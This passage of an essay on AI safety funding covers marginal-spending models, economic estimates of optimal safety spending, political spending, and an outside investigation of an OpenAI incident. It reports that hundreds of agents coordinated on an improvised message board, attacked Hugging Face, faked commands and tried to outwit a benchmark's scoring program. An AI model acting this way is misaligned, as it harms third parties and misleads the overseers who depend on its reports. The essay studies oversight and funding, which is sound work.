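On this view, donors should pay for things companies would not do on their own, such as very ambitious alignment research, ways to verify an international treaty, and policy advocacy.

The argument about governments is the weaker of the two. It seems to favour letting accidents happen, and nobody can promise that the next one will be small enough to learn from. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an outside investigator's article in Planned Obsolescence, calls the break-in a major warning that might be the last. Even the company concerned can miss a warning. An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but its significance was not clear to the leaders who handled a related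 security incident on 5 July. The effective altruist accepts that preventing accidents becomes essential once AI systems could take control from people, and says this could happen soon.

Outside safety work can replace some of what companies would have spent, but it can also lead them to spend more. If a public test shows that one model is easier to hijack than its rivals, its developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem.

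### Two models of an extra billion

Two simple models show how much the size of the labs' budgets matters. Both use the same round numbers:

- outside safety spending: $2 billion a year
- the labs' own safety spending: $2 billion, an assumption equal to about 3% of their research
- capability research: $60 billion, within the earlier range for frontier research

Total safety effort is therefore $4 billion. Both models also assume that this effort has halved the removable risk, meaning the part that spending could eliminate. The 50% figure is invented, and a different one would change every result below, but the contrast between the models would remain.

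In the **total-effort model**, only the amount of safety work counts, and each further dollar achieves less than the one before:

- share of removable risk left = 0.5 ^ (safety effort ÷ 4)

In the **relative-effort model**, safety work has to keep up with capability research:

- share of removable risk left = 0.5 ^ (ratio of safety to capability effort ÷ today's ratio)

An extra $1 billion raises safety effort to $5 billion. In both models, this reduces the remaining risk from 50% to 0.5 ^ 1.25 = 42%, a drop of 8 percentage points. The models' results differ once capability spending changes.

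| Situation | Total effort: risk left | Extra $1 billion removes | Relative effort: risk left | Extra $1 billion removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.0% | 8.0 points | 50.0% | 8.0 points |
| Capability research doubles | 50.0% | 8.0 points | 70.7% | 5.9 points |
| Labs' safety spending rises to $10 billion | 12.5% | 2.0 points | 12.5% | 2.0 points |
| Capability research and labs' safety spending both double | 35.4% | 5.6 points | 59.5% | 4.9 points |

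The total-effort model's formula includes neither capability research nor capex, so the gap between $2 billion and $730 billion has no effect in the model. An outside dollar achieves less as the labs' own safety spending rises. If the labs spent $10 billion on safety, an extra outside billion would achieve a quarter of what it does today, but only because most of the removable risk would already be gone.

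In the relative-effort model, doubling company spending on capability research raises the remaining risk from 50% to 70.7% and cuts the effect of an extra billion dollars by about a quarter. Bringing the risk back to 50% would take another $4 billion a year, twice what outside funders now commit.

Under the relative-effort model, shifting money from capability research to safety inside the labs is also valuable. If a rule moved one percentage point of the labs' $62 billion research budget this way, safety effort would rise to $4.62 billion, capability research would fall to $59.38 billion, and the remaining risk would drop by 5.5 points. Donors would have to give about $670 million more every year to achieve the same reduction.

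Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds a much fuller model in which safety learning depends on safety's share of a lab's compute rather than the amount. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety, most heavily at the start, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan assumes the 75% for a period of very rapid AI progress, so the size of the improvement is only illustrative. A donor can't make such a shift, though a lab or a regulator can.

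How the labs react changes the results as much as the choice of model does. If they cut their own safety spending by 50 cents for every extra outside dollar and do not put the savings into capability research, the extra billion removes 4.1 points instead of 8.0. If they cut a full dollar, it removes nothing. If outside tests instead led them to spend 50 cents more on safety, it would remove 11.4 points.

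### What would tell the models apart

The July break-in required fixes of both kinds. It began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Finding and repairing the broken tasks costs the same however many agents later take the test, as in the total-effort model. The cost of monitoring the agents' reasoning grows with the number of runs, because twice as many runs produce roughly twice as much text to check.

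A better test would measure the cost of reaching a fixed safety score on each new generation of models. A flat cost would support the total-effort model, while a cost that rose in line with capability budgets would support the relative-effort model. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on somewhat larger models, but this only weakly supports the total-effort model because those models were still far smaller than frontier ones.

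### How much society should spend

Some economists ask how much a society should spend on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk of death from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high.

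In Jones's model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption and spending *x* on reducing the risk of human extinction. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

- u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. Spending lowers the risk along a curve with diminishing returns:

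- δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀, a fraction φ of it is removable, and α measures how effective the spending is. The two models above use the same kind of curve. Jones's main assumptions are:

- a 1% risk of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything;
- half of that risk is removable;
- spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption;
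- future generations count for nothing.

With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3%, and valuing one future generation raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, in which optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

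A back-of-the-envelope version gives a lower figure, 1.8% of GDP. It multiplies cautious values for the percentage fall in risk for each 1% of extra spending (0.01), the risk itself (1%) and the value of life (180).

A later extension by another author adds modest altruism. People can also spend money on saving strangers, and their concern for strangers is estimated from rich countries' foreign aid budgets. Since preventing extinction would protect about 8 billion people, the 1.8% rises to 4%.

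One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, according to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; OOMs are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). That is about 150 times what outside funders expect to commit in 2026.

**A problem with the baseline.** The 15.8% fails a simple check against Jones's own figures in the March 2025 version. The calculation below uses consumption of $56,000 per person, which is lower than GDP per person and so favours the result:

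- cost: 15.8% × $56,000 × 10 years = about $88,000 per person
- benefit: the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, and 0.33% × $10 million = $33,000 per person

The recommended spending costs well over twice what the benefit is worth. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but seems to count the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. Counting all ten would make the best level of spending zero under the baseline assumptions.

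That does not show that society should spend nothing. Surveyed AI researchers gave a median extinction risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With an initial risk of 5% and no other changes, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Dividing the back-of-the-envelope result by ten leaves 0.18% of GDP, or about $52 billion a year, which is still far above current safety funding. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified under most of the assumptions considered.

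Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should pay at least 10% of consumption each year for AI safety, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. But they compare a risky future with one in which success is certain, so their figure is the most that safety would be worth and isn't evidence of whether money can buy it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes an AI with the wrong aims will harm people, without analyzing its incentives to harm or help them. Jones also told Gilson (2026) that he can't say "exactly" what the right number is.

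The optimal total for society doesn't settle a donor's choice, because it can be enormous even if the next dollar achieves very little. Under Jones's assumption about effectiveness, the first $1 billion removes about 0.0024% of the removable risk. The two models above assume that an extra $1 billion removes 8 percentage points, over 3,000 times as much.

| Assumption about $1 billion | Expected lives saved worldwide | Cost per life |
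|---|---|---|
| Jones's effectiveness | About 960 | About $1 million |
| The two models' effectiveness | About 3.2 million | About $310 |

Both rows use Jones's 1% risk, half of it removable, and a world population of 8 billion. The best global health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so AI safety is a poor use of a donor's money under the first row's assumptions and an excellent one under the second's. If only American lives counted, Jones's effectiveness estimate would imply a cost of about $25 million per life saved, more than the $10 million value of a life used in the model.

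No experiment has measured this effectiveness, and it probably varies enormously between projects, so a donor learns more from looking at particular kinds of work than from any society-wide target.

### What an outside investigation added

A company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own accidents, because an embarrassing finding can drive away customers or help someone sue it. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can add and how much they still depend on the company.

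Two people from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models. A rough estimate of the cost is:

- use of the models: about $400,000, according to METR
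- staff: 3 people × 4 weeks × 40 hours × $150 = $72,000

The staff figure is based on all three working full time from the agreement to publication. It may be too low because it leaves out any help they had. Even so, the investigation probably cost well under $1 million. METR's whole budget for 2025 was around $8.2 million, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an unofficial profile.

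About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In about 7% of the records they reviewed, investigators found that agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run.

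On the agents' motive, OpenAI's post calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver", while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they already had the answers but expected it to reject them. The two explanations overlap, since OpenAI's post also describes the agents' attempts to outwit the scoring program. But they suggest different priorities, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them.

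The investigators' criticism improved the evidence OpenAI gave them. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After their second draft pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records from a broader search.

It is much less clear whether the investigators changed any safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's changes on 18 August, eight days before the investigators published. OpenAI had already seen their private drafts, which may have influenced the changes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the assessment "informed its own analysis", but OpenAI does not credit the investigators with any of the new safeguards it lists.

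**How far it depended on consent.** OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in at all. It also set important limits:

- It chose the dates that the investigation covered and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had proposed itself.
- The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.
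- The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the removals noted in the report. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during editing.

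A larger grant would have solved only some of these problems. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents that made frequent mistakes, and more staff could have checked more of that work. But no amount of funding would have let the investigators ask more than the seven questions they were allowed.

### Independence, policy work and training

Donations fund METR, but its fundraising page says it cannot accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder describes a looser rule in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that allows donations from individual lab employees under certain conditions. If the stricter rule applies, METR cannot directly use much of the new wealth from Anthropic's listing, so money from donors without ties to the labs is worth more to METR than to a group that can accept gifts from anyone.

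The founder also says that fundraising limits METR's hiring, especially as AI companies raise their pay. The labs' budgets therefore matter even for work that is valuable because it is independent, since the same grant would pay for fewer investigators if lab salaries doubled.

A lab may support a law that its rivals would find harder to follow, but it has little reason to fund arguments against its own plans. Outside groups can draft rules before an accident, so that officials have them ready when the public takes notice. They can also explain an accident to officials who have seen only a headline. One advocate in Germany has found that politicians are often shocked when they hear the Hugging Face case in detail.

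Grants for training people are harder to judge because their value depends partly on where the graduates go. The labs will hire many of the people outside programmes train, so some grants end up subsidising company teams. But a lab has no commercial reason to train the staff of a regulator that will inspect it, or researchers who will publish its mistakes.

### Lobbying and elections

The gap in political spending is far smaller than the gap in capital spending, and in the 2026 midterm elections the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. Most of the money went through networks of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. The election figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

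| | For stricter rules | For lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Public First | Leading the Future |
| Midterm spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Federal lobbying in 2025 | $0.31 million, one group only | $105 million, AI industry |

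The industry is much further ahead in lobbying. The larger figure in the table is about 340 times the smaller, a ratio nearly as large as that of capex to safety funding. The true lobbying ratio must be lower, because the smaller figure covers only one group.

The industry's lobbying in 2025 and Leading the Future's midterm spending add up to $159 million, about 8% of what outside funders expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. Outside funders could therefore afford to match the industry's political spending, but not its spending on data centres.

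However, much of the safety money cannot legally move into politics. Charities cannot fund election campaigns, and private foundations face strict limits on lobbying. Individual donors can pay for both, but only with money they have not already given to a charity.

The industry could also respond by spending more. The super PAC Leading the Future raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). It still had $34 million in late October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

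Public First is also only partly an outside group, because its funders include Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If Congress considered a law that would hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, Public First would face a conflict of interest. Nobody can say what share of Public First's $63 million counts as outside money without knowing how much each funder gave.

Election spending by AI groups had mixed results. Bores, who wrote New York's state AI law, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June, although the AI groups supporting him spent almost twice as much as those opposing him. He thinks the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Public First had more success with Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of major AI laws in Colorado and California, who both won House seats.

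The win rates in the table are weak evidence of which side spent its money better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. In South Carolina, which usually votes heavily Republican, Leading the Future's Republican arm and another committee spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

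Public opinion may have limited the industry more than its opponents' budgets did. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. He links this restraint to public hostility towards data centres and AI. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That gives a campaign for stricter rules an initial advantage, though AI was not yet among the issues that decided most people's votes.

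### Which levers depend on scale

A safety project depends on scale if it would achieve much less when the labs' budgets doubled and its own stayed the same. If ten times as much money would not remove the project's main obstacle, it probably needs access or legal authority more than it needs another grant.

| Lever | What it mainly depends on | Effect of the labs' larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training of frontier models | Scale and access | Large: outsiders lack the chips and the models |
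| Methods that labs would soon develop themselves | Scale | Large: outside work mostly replaces company work |
| Research on small open-weight models | Skilled people | Small, if the results carry over to frontier models |
| Public tests of released models | Independence | Small, apart from higher salaries and token bills |
| Investigations of accidents | Independence and access | Small, but the company can refuse |
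| Advocacy and elections | Public support and political money | Moderate: companies can spend more in response |
| Mandatory inspections | Legal authority | Small, if the inspectors can hire qualified staff |
| Training people | Time and experienced teachers | Moderate: labs can outbid other employers |

The table also shows where one kind of grant can make another more useful. METR and Redwood needed less than $1 million to investigate, but they also needed an invitation from a company. If companies stop issuing invitations, a second team of investigators would have nothing to investigate. A successful campaign for a legal right of access would make both teams more effective.
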